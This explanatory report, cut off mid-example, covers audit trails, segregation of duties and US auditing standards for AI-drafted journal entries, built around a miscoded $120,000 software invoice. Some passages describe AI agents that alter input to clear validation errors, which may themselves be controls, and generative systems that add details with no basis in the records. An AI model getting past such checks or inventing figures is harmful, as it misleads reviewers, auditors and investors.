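# Audit trails and decision ownership for AI-generated journal entries and financial recommendations

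## How accounting entries are approved, and where AI now takes part

A journal entry is a dated record of equal debits and credits that changes the balances in a company's accounts. A debit raises an asset or an expense; a credit raises a debt or income, or lowers an asset. The complete set of accounts is the general ledger, which accountants use to prepare the financial statements. A proposed entry is a draft until it is posted, which makes it part of the general ledger.

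For most of the history of bookkeeping, people both drafted and checked the entries. Software makers now sell AI systems that read an invoice, choose the accounts and draft the entry, and some can also post it. Finance departments also use AI for estimates and forecasts that managers act on. In either case, when a figure is wrong, someone must be able to find out where it came from and who accepted it.

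### From an invoice to the financial statements

An entry normally starts with a source document, such as an invoice, a contract or a bank statement. The preparer works out which accounts the document affects, by how much and in which period, and drafts the entry. The reviewer, a different person, checks the draft and either approves it or sends it back. Posting the approved entry to the ledger updates the account balances. At the end of the month or year, accountants reconcile those balances by comparing them with a separate record, such as the bank's, and explaining any difference. They post adjusting entries where the ledger is wrong or incomplete, and then use the balances to prepare the income statement (revenue, expenses and profit) and the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes).

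Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. On 1 October it receives a $120,000 invoice for twelve months of software, starting that day. By year-end it has used three months, so $30,000 is an expense of the current year. The other $90,000 is a prepaid cost, which counts as an asset because the company is still owed nine months of software. An AI system reads the invoice and proposes to treat the whole amount as an expense.

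| Treatment | Date | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 October | Prepaid software $120,000 | Accounts payable $120,000 |
| Correct | End of October, November and December, each | Software expense $10,000 | Prepaid software $10,000 |
| AI's proposal | 1 October | Software expense $120,000 | Accounts payable $120,000 |

The AI's entry balances, its supplier, date and total match the invoice, and the amount owed is right. But it uses the wrong account, which puts $90,000 of next year's cost into this year. This year's profit before tax and the company's assets are each $90,000 too low, and next year's profit will be $90,000 too high if nobody corrects the error. The year-end correction is simple (debit prepaid software $90,000, credit software expense $90,000), but a reviewer who only checks the total against the invoice will miss the error and approve the draft.

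### Why two people handle one entry

Segregation of duties separates the preparer from the reviewer so that no one person or system can both make and approve the same change. This guards against fraud, since an employee who could do both might invent a supplier and approve its invoices. It also guards against error, because people are poor at spotting their own mistakes.

Segregation of duties is one part of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures that give reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Another part is the management review control, in which a manager examines figures or documents and follows up on anything that looks wrong. In the software example, a manager comparing monthly spending would see $120,000 of software expense in October and none in November, and might ask why. Because this check comes after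 posting, it can catch an error that the reviewer missed.

Anyone testing these controls later needs an audit trail, the linked records that trace a figure back to its source documents, processing steps and approvals. Internal auditors work for the company and test its controls for management and the board. External auditors come from an independent firm and give investors and lenders an opinion on the financial statements, following auditing standards that govern the evidence they need.

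### Where AI can enter the sequence

The accounting firm BDO describes three versions of the invoice workflow in *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, its guidance for financial controllers, the managers who run a company's accounting. The table adds a fourth, automatic posting, which means posting an AI-generated entry without a person approving it.

| Workflow | Who drafts | Who checks and submits | Who approves | People who see the entry before posting |
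|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Preparer | Preparer | Reviewer | Two |
| AI drafts | AI | Preparer | Reviewer | Two |
| AI drafts and submits | AI | No person | Reviewer | One |
| Automatic posting | AI | No person | No person | None |

BDO considers that a traditional audit approach may often still be appropriate when AI drafts a journal entry and a preparer checks it, because there are "still effectively four eyes on the journal entry." If the AI also submits the entry, BDO treats this as a different workflow that may need more audit attention. Auditors may then have to study independent assurance reports on the AI's supplier and judge whether the automated control operates effectively.

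Removing one check matters this much because it changes what the company relies on. BDO compares AI with the scripts and spreadsheets that accountants already use. If an accountant runs a script and then reviews the result properly, that review is the control. If the company relies on the tool to produce a complete and accurate result without that review, the tool may become part of the control. The auditor then considers who can access the tool, who can change it and what logic it follows.

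Corporate Finance Institute's *AI Agents for Month-End Close Automation* draws the line differently, holding that an agent which prepares entries preserves segregation of duties so long as a designated approver reviews and posts them. That is formally right, because the agent can't approve its own work. But only one person now looks at the invoice instead of two, and that person sees it with an account already filled in. In the software example, there is no longer a preparer who might have known that the contract ran for a year. BDO's reading therefore seems safer.

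Automatic posting also removes the last reviewer. People still set the tests that an entry must pass and handle the items that fail, known as exceptions. BDO lists automated journal entries with little human oversight among the uses that call for the most caution, along with invoice approvals and accounting estimates. Corporate Finance Institute goes further, holding that a well-governed agent drafts entries and never posts them on its own.

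### Fixed rules, robotic automation and generative AI

Accounting software produced entries long before generative AI. The oldest method is the fixed rule, such as "code every invoice from this supplier to software expense". Robotic process automation repeats a set sequence of steps, such as copying figures from a spreadsheet into the ledger system. It cannot interpret context or handle exceptions, as Corporate Finance Institute explains. Generative AI models learn from large data sets and produce new content, so they can read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout and propose an account for it. An AI agent uses such a model to plan and carry out a series of steps.

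These methods fail in different ways. A rule that sends one supplier's invoices to software expense will get the $120,000 invoice wrong in the same way every year, so one test finds the fault and one change fixes it. A generative model may use the words "twelve months" to propose a prepaid cost, which that rule could never do. But it may also treat two similar invoices differently, so a correct answer on the first is weaker evidence that it will get the second right. In *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting*, Goel (2026), who heads the accounting software company Maxima, urges auditors to find out which type of AI they are dealing with before they evaluate its output. Goel describes AI that follows predefined logic as testable and consistent, and warns that AI that interprets data freely can introduce errors or details with no basis in the records.

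One product often combines several methods. Microsoft's Payables Agent, which drafts purchase invoices, looks for a supplier by exact registration number, then by similar name and address, and uses an AI search when exact matching fails, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. A reviewer needs to know which fields in a draft come from an exact match and which come from a model's best guess, since the same draft may contain both.

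The agent's route through the software varies too. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, its steps "aren't hardcoded." The agent follows general instructions in ordinary language, reads the captions and tooltips on each page, and chooses its next step from what it finds there. It can also read an error message and change its input to clear the error. This is convenient, but a validation error is often a control, and an input that clears it may still be wrong.

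### What current products do

The Payables Agent is the closest match to the software example, since Microsoft built it for overheads such as rent, phone bills and software subscriptions. Microsoft's release plan lists the public preview for 4 July 2025 and general availability for 7 November 2025. A supplier emails a PDF invoice to a mailbox that the agent monitors. The agent extracts the text and amounts, identifies the supplier, suggests a ledger account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice. It can also recommend a deferral template, a setting that spreads a cost over several months, which the $120,000 invoice needs. If the agent leaves the template out and the person checking the draft doesn't notice, the whole cost is recorded in October.

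Microsoft states that the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval and that it asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier or classify a line. The agent can create a record for a new supplier, but as a form of segregation of duties, the software blocks that record until a person releases it. Microsoft included this block because companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by calling the supplier's finance department.

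Microsoft also warns that the account suggestions can be inaccurate and that the system can't understand business context as people do. It compared the agent with human reviewers on hundreds of invoice scenarios, but gives no error rate in the FAQ. The suggestions draw on a company's past invoices and accounting decisions, so if a company has always expensed its annual subscriptions, the agent may well propose expensing them again. The amount of human checking may also change. Microsoft's preview documentation says some steps in the process should become optional in time, depending on how the customer configures the agent.

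Other products work at the end of the month. On 27 July 2026, BlackLine (2026) announced the general availability of Verity Prepare, a group of agents that read supporting documents, match transactions, explain differences and assemble a reconciliation for a person to sign off. BlackLine reports that early adopters cut manual preparation time by up to 92%. In *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, Fulmore (2026) advises accountants to treat such vendor figures as marketing until a client's own data reproduces them.

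BlackLine and SAP also sell agents for accruals, the entries that record the cost of goods or services a company has received but not yet been invoiced for. BlackLine's agent calculates an amount from contracts, past invoices and email confirmations, contacts people inside and outside the company for missing details, and drafts the entry. The agent in SAP's *Automate journal entry preparation for manual accruals* gives accountants a filled-in list of entries to review and confirm.

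On 25 March 2025, FloQast (2025) launched a Journal Entry Agent that automates "creating and posting accrual entries" from data in Coupa, a purchasing system. The company describes accountants as moving from preparers to reviewers, which fits the workflow in which AI drafts and submits, but its announcement doesn't specify whether the review comes before or after posting. Companies can also build their own agents. Microsoft's *Reinventing business process with AI* lists journal entries as a job for custom agents, which can create them in the ledger system when a set event occurs. The company that builds the agent decides whether a person reviews the entries before they are posted.

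Microsoft's Account Reconciliation Agent compares the general ledger with more detailed records, such as the list of unpaid supplier invoices. Microsoft still labelled it a preview on a product page from mid-2026. AlfaPeople's *Month-End Closing in Minutes with the Account Reconciliation Agent* (2026), a blog post from a Microsoft partner, gave September 2026 as the general availability date for an expanded version. That version lets accountants approve matches in groups, instead of confirming hundreds one by one, and generate journal entries in bulk. AlfaPeople says this cuts the work from half a day to two hours. Some of that time is saved because people look at fewer items individually, so a group approval is weaker evidence that anyone examined a particular entry.

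### How widely finance departments use AI

The broadest recent figures come from KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders in 20 countries. Three-quarters said their finance function actively used AI, up from 30% in 2024. 537 respondents (53%) had reached at least the scaling stage with AI agents, and 76% of organisations were using AI in financial planning.

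These numbers probably overstate use among companies as a whole. KPMG surveyed only organisations with revenue of at least $250 million ($500 million in the United States), and 58% of respondents worked in technology or financial services, which are further ahead than most sectors. The scope of the question also changed between 2024 and 2026, so the rise from 30% to 75% is better evidence that use grew than of how much it grew. "Use in finance" covers everything from summarising a report to drafting an entry, and the survey does not report what share of companies let AI prepare or post journal entries.

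KPMG also asked whether organisations could produce audit evidence about their AI efficiently and without disruption. Of the 1,013 respondents, 42% strongly agreed. In total, 829 agreed at least to some extent, and only 66 disagreed. These answers are self-assessments that no auditor tested. The finding that only 29% formally track where their adoption of AI fails may be more informative.

KPMG, which sells assurance services for AI, draws a stronger conclusion from the same question. Among those who agreed, 33% reported a significant reduction in errors, compared with 6% of those who disagreed. But only 66 respondents disagreed, so that 6% is about four respondents. Well-run finance departments might also be more likely both to agree and to reduce errors, regardless of how they use AI.

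### How a recommendation differs from an entry

Much of the AI use that KPMG measured produces no journal entry. A financial recommendation is an AI-generated estimate, forecast or proposed action for a person to decide on. For the company in the example, an AI system might forecast next year's software spending or recommend against renewing the subscription. Neither changes a balance in the general ledger. The effect comes later, when a manager signs a contract or sets a budget, and by then the forecast may be hard to find.

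The standard of correctness also differs. Anyone can work out the right entry for the $120,000 invoice from the document and the calendar. A forecast of software spending can't be checked this way on the day someone relies on it, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong. For both, the decision owner is the named person who has the authority to accept or reject the output and who answers for the result. The reviewer's approval of an entry is at least a starting point for identifying that person, but a forecast may pass through several meetings without anyone formally accepting it.

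The two categories also overlap. An estimate of how much customers will fail to pay starts as a recommendation and becomes an entry once an accountant records it. Microsoft's *Account reconciliation* describes reconciliation software in which an agent suggests the most likely action when the general ledger and a detailed record disagree. The user may follow the suggestion and create an adjusting entry, link two transactions that belong together, or accept the difference and leave the ledger unchanged.

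If a user selects "create journal entry" but never creates or posts the entry, the item still appears on the page for addressed exceptions. Microsoft tells users to review that page and undo the action, which returns the item to the open list. Until someone does, the workspace shows the difference as addressed even though the general ledger has not changed.

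## What auditors must be able to trace

An auditor who accepted Microsoft's page of addressed exceptions without checking the ledger would count a difference as settled when it was still there. To avoid this mistake, auditors trace figures back through the company's records and test the controls over them. The US rules for this work apply whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent drafted the entry, and none sets a separate standard for AI.

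### What the law requires of companies

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers companies that register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it. They must keep books, records and accounts that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail." They must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

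- Management authorises the company's transactions.
- The company records them well enough to prepare its financial statements and keep track of its assets.
- Only people with management's authorisation have access to those assets.
- The company compares its records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

"Reasonable" here means the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. One miscoded software invoice is an ordinary bookkeeping mistake, but if an AI system miscodes every annual subscription and no control would catch it, the company may be failing in its duty to maintain adequate controls.

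The Act's definition of records includes information in machine language, so an AI agent's log can be a record. But the Act doesn't list processing steps that a company must keep. For the $120,000 software invoice, a company that keeps the invoice, the contract and the posted entry can argue that, even without a log, these reflect the transaction in reasonable detail. The argument is much weaker for an accrual that an AI system calculated from emails and past bills, because there may be no invoice yet and the log may be the only explanation of the amount.

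Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*15 USC 7262*) requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) and to give management's assessment of whether it was effective at the end of the year. The chief executive and chief financial officer also personally certify the company's reports. Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to attest to management's assessment, but many companies are exempt from this requirement.

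One exemption covers companies that are neither "accelerated" nor "large accelerated" filers, categories the SEC defines by size. Under the SEC's 2020 rules, this group broadly consists of companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million, plus those with revenue under $100 million and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million. The other exemption covers emerging growth companies, which can keep that status for up to about five years after going public. Exempt companies still have to keep accurate records, maintain controls and publish management's assessment of those controls. Their auditors still audit the financial statements but don't have to give an opinion on whether the review of AI-drafted entries works. These companies often have few accountants, so one person may be the only check on the software.

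### How auditors test a control

Auditors of public companies must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee them. The main standard for an audit opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is *AS 2201*. The auditor starts with the financial statements, identifies the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible, and selects for testing the controls that address that risk. A misstatement is material if it would matter to investors.

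To understand how an error could arise, auditors often perform a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the financial records with the same documents and systems the company's staff use. At each important step, they ask staff what the procedure requires. This is harder when an AI agent chose the account for the entry. Auditors can question the employee who set up the agent, but the employee may not know why it proposed recording a particular invoice as software expense.

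The auditor then tests whether the control's design would prevent or detect a material misstatement if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. A procedure that only requires the reviewer to compare the supplier, date and total with the invoice fails this test for the software invoice, however reliably the reviewer follows it.

If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. AS 2201 ranks the tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people produces the least and is never enough by itself. Watching them work produces more, followed by inspecting documents and then re-performing the control.

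For an invoice approval, inspecting documents might mean finding the reviewer's name and the time of approval. Re-performance means repeating the review using the invoice and contract. If the AI's draft was correct, re-performance can't show whether the reviewer checked it, because a careful review and an approval without looking lead to the same posted entry. Auditors can learn more from drafts that were wrong, because the reviewer should have changed or rejected them.

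AS 2201 treats automated controls as generally less risky than those that rely on a person, provided that the relevant IT general controls work, such as those over who can access and change the software. This assumption suits a fixed rule better than a generative model, whose output can vary even when nobody has changed the software. COSO, whose control framework most US companies use for their assessments, issued guidance on generative AI in 2026.

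Auditors often test controls before year-end, then decide what additional evidence they need for the remaining months, based partly on whether the controls have changed significantly. If the supplier replaces the agent's model in November, auditors may learn little from a test of September's invoices about how the agent handled December's.

#### Why a weak control can matter before anyone finds an error

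The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement, the deficiency is a material weakness, and management can't conclude that ICFR is effective.

A steady stream of errors can be harder to see than a single large one. Suppose the company begins the year with no software subscriptions, then signs four $120,000 annual contracts on the first day of every month. The AI system expenses all 48 in full. Recorded software expense is $480,000 every month, so a manager who compares one month with the next sees nothing odd. The correct expense would have risen from $40,000 in January to $480,000 in December. By year-end, the company has overstated its expenses and understated its assets by $2.64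 million.

The manager's monthly comparison could be a compensating control, which makes up for a weakness elsewhere. But under AS 2201 it counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A manager looking for sudden jumps would have caught the single invoice in October but would miss this one.

### Searching for fraudulent entries

Senior managers can sometimes override controls by posting a false entry or telling staff to post one, so auditors must look for fraudulent entries even when controls appear to work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, auditors learn who can initiate entries and what approvals those entries need, ask the people involved about unusual activity, and check selected entries against supporting evidence. Good controls may reduce this testing but can't replace it.

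Before selecting entries to test, the auditor needs a complete list of them. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on journal entries (2025), aimed mainly at auditors of smaller public companies, lists failure to test the list's completeness among the common deficiencies that inspectors found. One way to test it is to add all the listed entries to the opening balances and check whether the results match the closing balances. If an agent posted entries that the list omits, the totals won't agree.

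Auditors usually narrow the list with filters. AS 2401 describes characteristics that fraudulent entries often share, such as an unusual account or user. These reflect how people hide false entries, and several change when software drafts the entries. The last column of the table gives possible additional tests, which the PCAOB does not require.

| Characteristic in AS 2401 | Possible effect of an AI agent | What an auditor could also look for |
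|---|---|---|
| Made by someone who doesn't normally make entries | All entries carry the agent's user name, so none stands out | People who changed the agent's instructions or its drafts |
| Recorded at period end with little or no explanation | The model writes a fluent explanation for every entry | Explanations that conflict with the source document |
| Made to a seldom-used account | An agent that draws on past entries favours familiar accounts, even when they are wrong | A change in how the company treats the same supplier |
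| Round numbers or a consistent ending | The agent calculates exact-looking amounts from a false assumption | Amounts whose inputs nobody can find |

A finance director who wants to report a higher profit could tell the agent to treat one consultant's fees as payment for the next twelve months, although the consultant has already done the work. The agent would then propose a prepaid cost for each invoice, with a plausible description and its own user name. A filter that selects only manual entries would miss all of them. The best evidence is the record of who changed the instruction and when.

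The PCAOB staff similarly said, without mentioning AI, that the risk of management override "is not limited to journal entries processed manually." They also criticised auditors who couldn't explain how they had considered manual and automated entries when choosing their criteria.

A filter can also select too many entries. In an agent's first year, its user name is new, so a search for unusual users may select everything it drafted. The auditor can't simply ignore those results, because the staff expect an appropriate reason for leaving out entries that meet the fraud criteria. Looking at the people behind the agent's account would make the filter useful again, but only if the company records who they are.

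### How reliable the evidence is

Auditors must be able to find a document and judge whether they can rely on it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and original documents are generally more reliable than copies or converted versions. When a company produces information itself, the auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by gathering more of the same quality.

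Under paragraph .10A of the standard, when a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over that process. The requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so calendar year 2026 is the first full year it covers.

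Two cases in the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) are relevant to invoices read by AI. In the first, suppliers send the company a large number of PDF invoices, each for a small fraction of its operating expenses, and the company stores them exactly as received. The risk of misstatement is low, and the suppliers are not related to the company. The auditor concludes there is at most a remote possibility that the PDFs have changed in a way that makes them unreliable. PCAOB staff would not recommend treating the lack of a separate test as a breach of the standards.

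In the second case, a company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it into a format its accounting system can use. Here the auditor does need to test the information, for example by comparing a selection of payments with bank statements or by testing the controls over the conversion.

When an AI system reads an invoice, the stored PDF is like the invoices in the first case, but the extracted supplier name, amount and service dates are more like the converted bank feed, because the company has processed them. An auditor can read the dates directly in the PDF. But an auditor who uses software to search 10,000 extracted service dates for missing prepaid costs first has to establish that the extraction was accurate. If the AI system failed to record the twelve-month period, the search would miss the prepaid cost.

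How the auditor selects items also matters. Under AS 1105, auditors can pick specific items because they look suspicious, but they can't project the results to the whole population. If a company gives its auditor 60 invoices that its AI flagged as doubtful, and people handled all 60 correctly, this is evidence about how the company deals with exceptions. It doesn't show that the thousands of unflagged invoices are correct, and the $120,000 invoice might well be among them.

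### Tracing the invoice back to the contract

Suppose a reviewer approved the AI's proposal and nobody has corrected it. The income statement includes $120,000 of software expense, and the auditor works backwards from that figure.

| Step | What the auditor examines | What may be missing if the company didn't record the AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| From the income statement to the ledger | The accounts that make up the expense line | Usually nothing, because this step comes after posting |
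| From the account balance to the entry | The entry of 1 October, its user name and its posting time | Any sign that AI drafted it, if only the approver's name appears |
| From the entry to the draft and approval | The original draft, later changes and the approval | Which fields the AI filled in and which a person changed |
| From the draft to the invoice | The PDF as received and the data taken from it | Whether the AI misread the invoice or read it correctly and chose the wrong account |
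| From the invoice to the contract | The agreed service period and price | Whether the AI had access to the contract |

The auditor can work out the right treatment from the contract without knowing how the original entry was made, so this invoice can be corrected even if the AI record is missing.

Without a record, it is difficult to find out how many other entries are wrong. If the AI misread a date on one badly scanned page, the error may be isolated. If it expenses all subscriptions unless someone tells it otherwise, the auditor needs to look at every annual contract, and the misstatement could be closer to the $2.64 million in the earlier example. The auditor may have to test many more invoices to tell which happened. The company also can't show that its reviewer changed bad drafts in other cases, which might have been good evidence that the control worked.

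Where the trace starts also matters. An auditor who starts from the prepaid software account won't find this invoice, because it has no entry there. Under AS 1105, the relevance of a test depends partly on whether the auditor designs it to find overstatement or understatement. To find missing assets, the auditor could read contracts and trace them to the ledger, or check large expenses for payments that cover a later period.

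### Company records and auditors' working papers

The documents in this trace belong to the company. Auditors keep their own working papers, which describe what they tested, what they found and why they reached their conclusions. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* governs these papers. They must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work and see who did it, who reviewed it and when. The firm must complete the set within 14 days after the auditor allows the company to use the audit report, then keep it for seven years. The firm may add documents but not remove any, and each addition must show its date, author and reason.

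AS 1215 does not set how long a company must keep an agent's log. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in February will find none for the 1 October invoice. The auditor can record that the log is missing, but can't recreate what the agent did.

The standard also requires auditors to keep information on significant matters that contradicts their final conclusions. A company has no equally explicit duty to keep the drafts its staff rejected. Suppose the AI correctly proposes recording a cost as prepaid and an employee changes it to an expense. The rejected draft would be valuable evidence, but some systems may save only the posted version.

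Auditors who use AI in their own work must document that use too. In an overview published by CalCPA, the California accountants' society, the accountant Svetlana Gadzhieva reports that PCAOB inspectors found firms had used AI to look for unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they assessed false alarms. The article doesn't identify the inspection reports, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Gadzhieva also describes a PCAOB board member's concern that inspectors might demand so much documentation of AI models that AI-assisted testing costs more to defend than manual sampling.

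### What regulators have added about AI

The statutes and PCAOB standards above are binding. Regulators have so far said much less about AI itself, and most of that is advice or plans for future work.

At a conference on 4 June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Dusza said staff might publish reminders and questions "over the next few months", but made no promise. Dusza's concerns included AI in outside suppliers' services, the quality of the data that AI systems use, and employees who introduce AI tools faster than management updates its risk assessment. The last concern matters for tracing because an auditor can't ask for the records of an agent that the finance director doesn't know about.

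The Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026), a monthly summary from a body that represents US public company auditors, lists two SEC developments for August. Neither is about AI, so the reminders were not among them, though the SEC may have issued them in another month. Even if it did, staff reminders would explain existing duties rather than create new ones.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets auditing standards for US private companies, published a two-part practice aid on AI in October 2026. One part covers companies that use AI in financial reporting, and the other covers auditors who use it. According to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, the aid advises auditors to determine early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. It also advises them to distinguish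 AI from standard automation, since the difference may affect their risk assessment. The aid covers poor data, invented output, bias and results that nobody can explain.

A practice aid is advice, so an auditor doesn't break a standard just by taking another approach. This one is also incomplete, and the AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of misstatement and evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. Those additions would cover the hardest parts of the invoice example, such as how much evidence an auditor needs when an agent has chosen the account.

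The PCAOB is further from new rules. It updated its agenda in autumn 2026 after inviting public comments on it for the first time (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes a project to amend AS 2401, partly to address developments in technology. In November 2026, staff were still evaluating feedback and developing a project plan. The existing list of fraud characteristics therefore remains in force, and auditors have to adapt their filters within it.

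PCAOB staff also plan guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects the audit. The board doesn't define the term there but appears to mean AI in general, and it gives no publication date. Meanwhile, many firms assume that existing standards allow them to use AI, though CalCPA's article says the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this interpretation.

The AICPA has issued a new fraud standard for private company audits, while the PCAOB has not yet proposed anything in its own fraud project. The AICPA's Statement on Auditing Standards No. 151 becomes mandatory for audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, and firms may adopt it sooner, according to the Center for Audit Quality.

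Many countries outside the United States use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The IAASB has proposed revisions to ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The drafts update the definition of audit evidence for digital information and strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. These changes could affect how auditors treat an agent's log or the data it extracts from an invoice. The current ISAs still apply, and the proposals are open for comment until 15 December 2026.

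The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) bases its auditing standards on the ISAs. In June 2025 it published guidance on how audit firms can use AI and document that use. The guidance adds no new requirements. Because it concerns auditors' own tools, it is more relevant to their working papers than to the records a company must keep about AI-drafted entries.

### What an audit firm may ask to see

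Auditors may make more specific requests of companies than any regulator does. In *Using AI in finance?*, an article that Deloitte produced, Markham interviewed Stuart Rubin, a managing director at the firm, about the records companies should prepare. For each AI-generated document or disclosure, Rubin recommends keeping the input data, a description of the AI process, and evidence of any manual or automated review, including how the company handled errors and exceptions.

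The article also recommends keeping an inventory of AI uses in financial reporting, recording changes to models and the assumptions and settings behind them, and comparing results with those of older processes. Rubin wants companies to keep an up-to-date record of who is responsible for design, data selection, deployment and oversight. The person who builds an AI system should not be the only one who validates it, which extends segregation of duties from individual entries to the system that drafts them.

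Rubin calls the per-document record "leading practice", a higher standard than the legal minimum. Deloitte sells services to companies adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in thorough preparation. No PCAOB standard requires a comparison with an older process for every AI tool, and a company may have good reason not to keep every item on the list for a tool that only summarises reports.

The requests still matter because the auditor decides how much evidence is enough to support an opinion. If a company can't supply a log, the auditor may be able to test more invoices or rely on a different control. But if the company restricts the scope of an audit of ICFR, AS 2201 requires the auditor to either disclaim an opinion (decline to give one) or withdraw from the engagement.

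## The case for relying on a person's review and signature

When a company can't show how its AI system chose an account, its auditor may be able to rely on a different control, most obviously a person's review of each draft before posting. On this view, an AI system is like a junior accountant or a complicated spreadsheet. It will sometimes be wrong, but its work is still useful because someone with more knowledge and authority checks it.

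### The AI as a junior preparer

Accounting departments have always depended on preparers who make mistakes. A trainee might well expense a full year's software subscription at once. Companies deal with this by having someone review the draft, not by studying how trainees think. The reviewer can reject the entry, has access to the contract, and may already know that the subscription runs until next September. That reviewer should arrive at $30,000 of expense for this year whether a trainee, a spreadsheet or an AI model drafted the entry.

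This approach is attractive mainly because it depends less on how the AI works. If a competent person properly checks every draft against the source documents, it matters much less that the AI's output varies or that its supplier replaces the model. The company also keeps a kind of control that auditors already know how to test.

BDO takes a similar position, telling controllers that from an audit perspective "the thought process remains consistent," which means identifying the risk and then the control that addresses it. It generally considers AI lower-risk when a preparer still answers for the work and a reviewer examines it properly. But it says more automation makes it more important for human review to be "real and well understood."

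In the Journal of Accountancy's *Shaping AI governance and controls*, Deloitte audit partner Bradley Niedzielski recommends treating AI as an assistant "always requiring human validation." Niedzielski argues that accountants used to spend most of their effort preparing data, and that AI has reversed this, leaving more time for review. The article is an advertising supplement and doesn't represent the journal's own position. A company could instead use the saved time to process more invoices with fewer people, and each invoice might then get no more attention than before.

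The Controllers Council, a body for corporate controllers, reports a similar view from a webinar it held with Goel's company, Maxima. Goel prefers to see AI as a co-preparer that does repetitive work while accountants review it, exercise judgement and remain responsible. According to the council's article, segregation of duties, approval records and audit trails are still necessary whether a person or an agent prepares the work.

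Goel also cited research in which general-purpose AI models, working alone, were about 56% to 59% accurate on 160 accounting tasks. At that rate, a reviewer would have to correct roughly four drafts in ten. The article doesn't name the models, and newer ones may do much better. Maxima, which sponsored the article, sells a specialised alternative to general-purpose models.

In the forum post *The AI Skills Nobody Taught Us*, an accountant describes supervising AI like a junior accountant, reviewing every AI-generated entry for a client's first month, then 50%, then 25%, and finally only spot-checking. A manager might do the same with a promising trainee, but the trainee remains the same person, whereas a software supplier can replace a model overnight. Once the accountant is only spot-checking, nobody reviews most entries, so this approach is closer to automatic posting than to the view that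 a person should check each entry.

### What makes a review testable

A signature shows that someone approved an entry, but not what they checked. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness." The alert explains how to apply existing requirements in the standard now called AS 2201, particularly to management review controls, in which reviewers often compare recorded amounts with expected ones. Most of its questions also apply to reviewing a single invoice.

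| What the auditor evaluates | Question for the software invoice |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's competence and authority | Does the reviewer understand prepaid costs, and can they reject the draft? |
| The reliability of the information | Does the reviewer use the contract, or dates that the AI extracted from it? |
| Precision | Could the review detect an error of $90,000? |
| Criteria for follow-up | What amount or feature requires the reviewer to investigate? |
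| Evidence of the review | What did the reviewer examine, conclude and change? |

A review's precision is the size of the smallest error it can reliably catch. It depends partly on how detailed the figures are, since a review of spending by branch is usually more precise than a review of the company's total. It also depends on whether the reviewer is checking the right thing. Even an exact match between the $120,000 total and the invoice doesn't show how much of the cost belongs to this year.

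The SEC issued its own guidance for company managers in 2007, but few seem to use it. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, conducted 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with their auditors. Company staff rarely mentioned the SEC guidance. They relied mostly on their auditors to learn what the PCAOB expected, and complained that these expectations kept changing.

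The staff also thought that demands for documentation had reached diminishing returns. Many of the reviews in the study involved subjective estimates, and each detailed explanation could lead to more questions and then more documentation. This is a serious objection to asking reviewers to record everything they think. The sample was small, though, and the Center for Audit Quality and a foundation affiliated with financial executives helped fund the research. The objection is also weaker for the software invoice, where a link to the contract and one line of arithmetic would be enough.

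### Two reviews of the same invoice

Suppose two reviewers receive the AI's proposal to record the whole $120,000 as software expense. The first sees that the supplier, date and total match the invoice and clicks "approve". The system records the reviewer's name and the time of approval. An auditor can't tell from that record whether the reviewer considered the length of the subscription, and the wrong entry suggests that they didn't.

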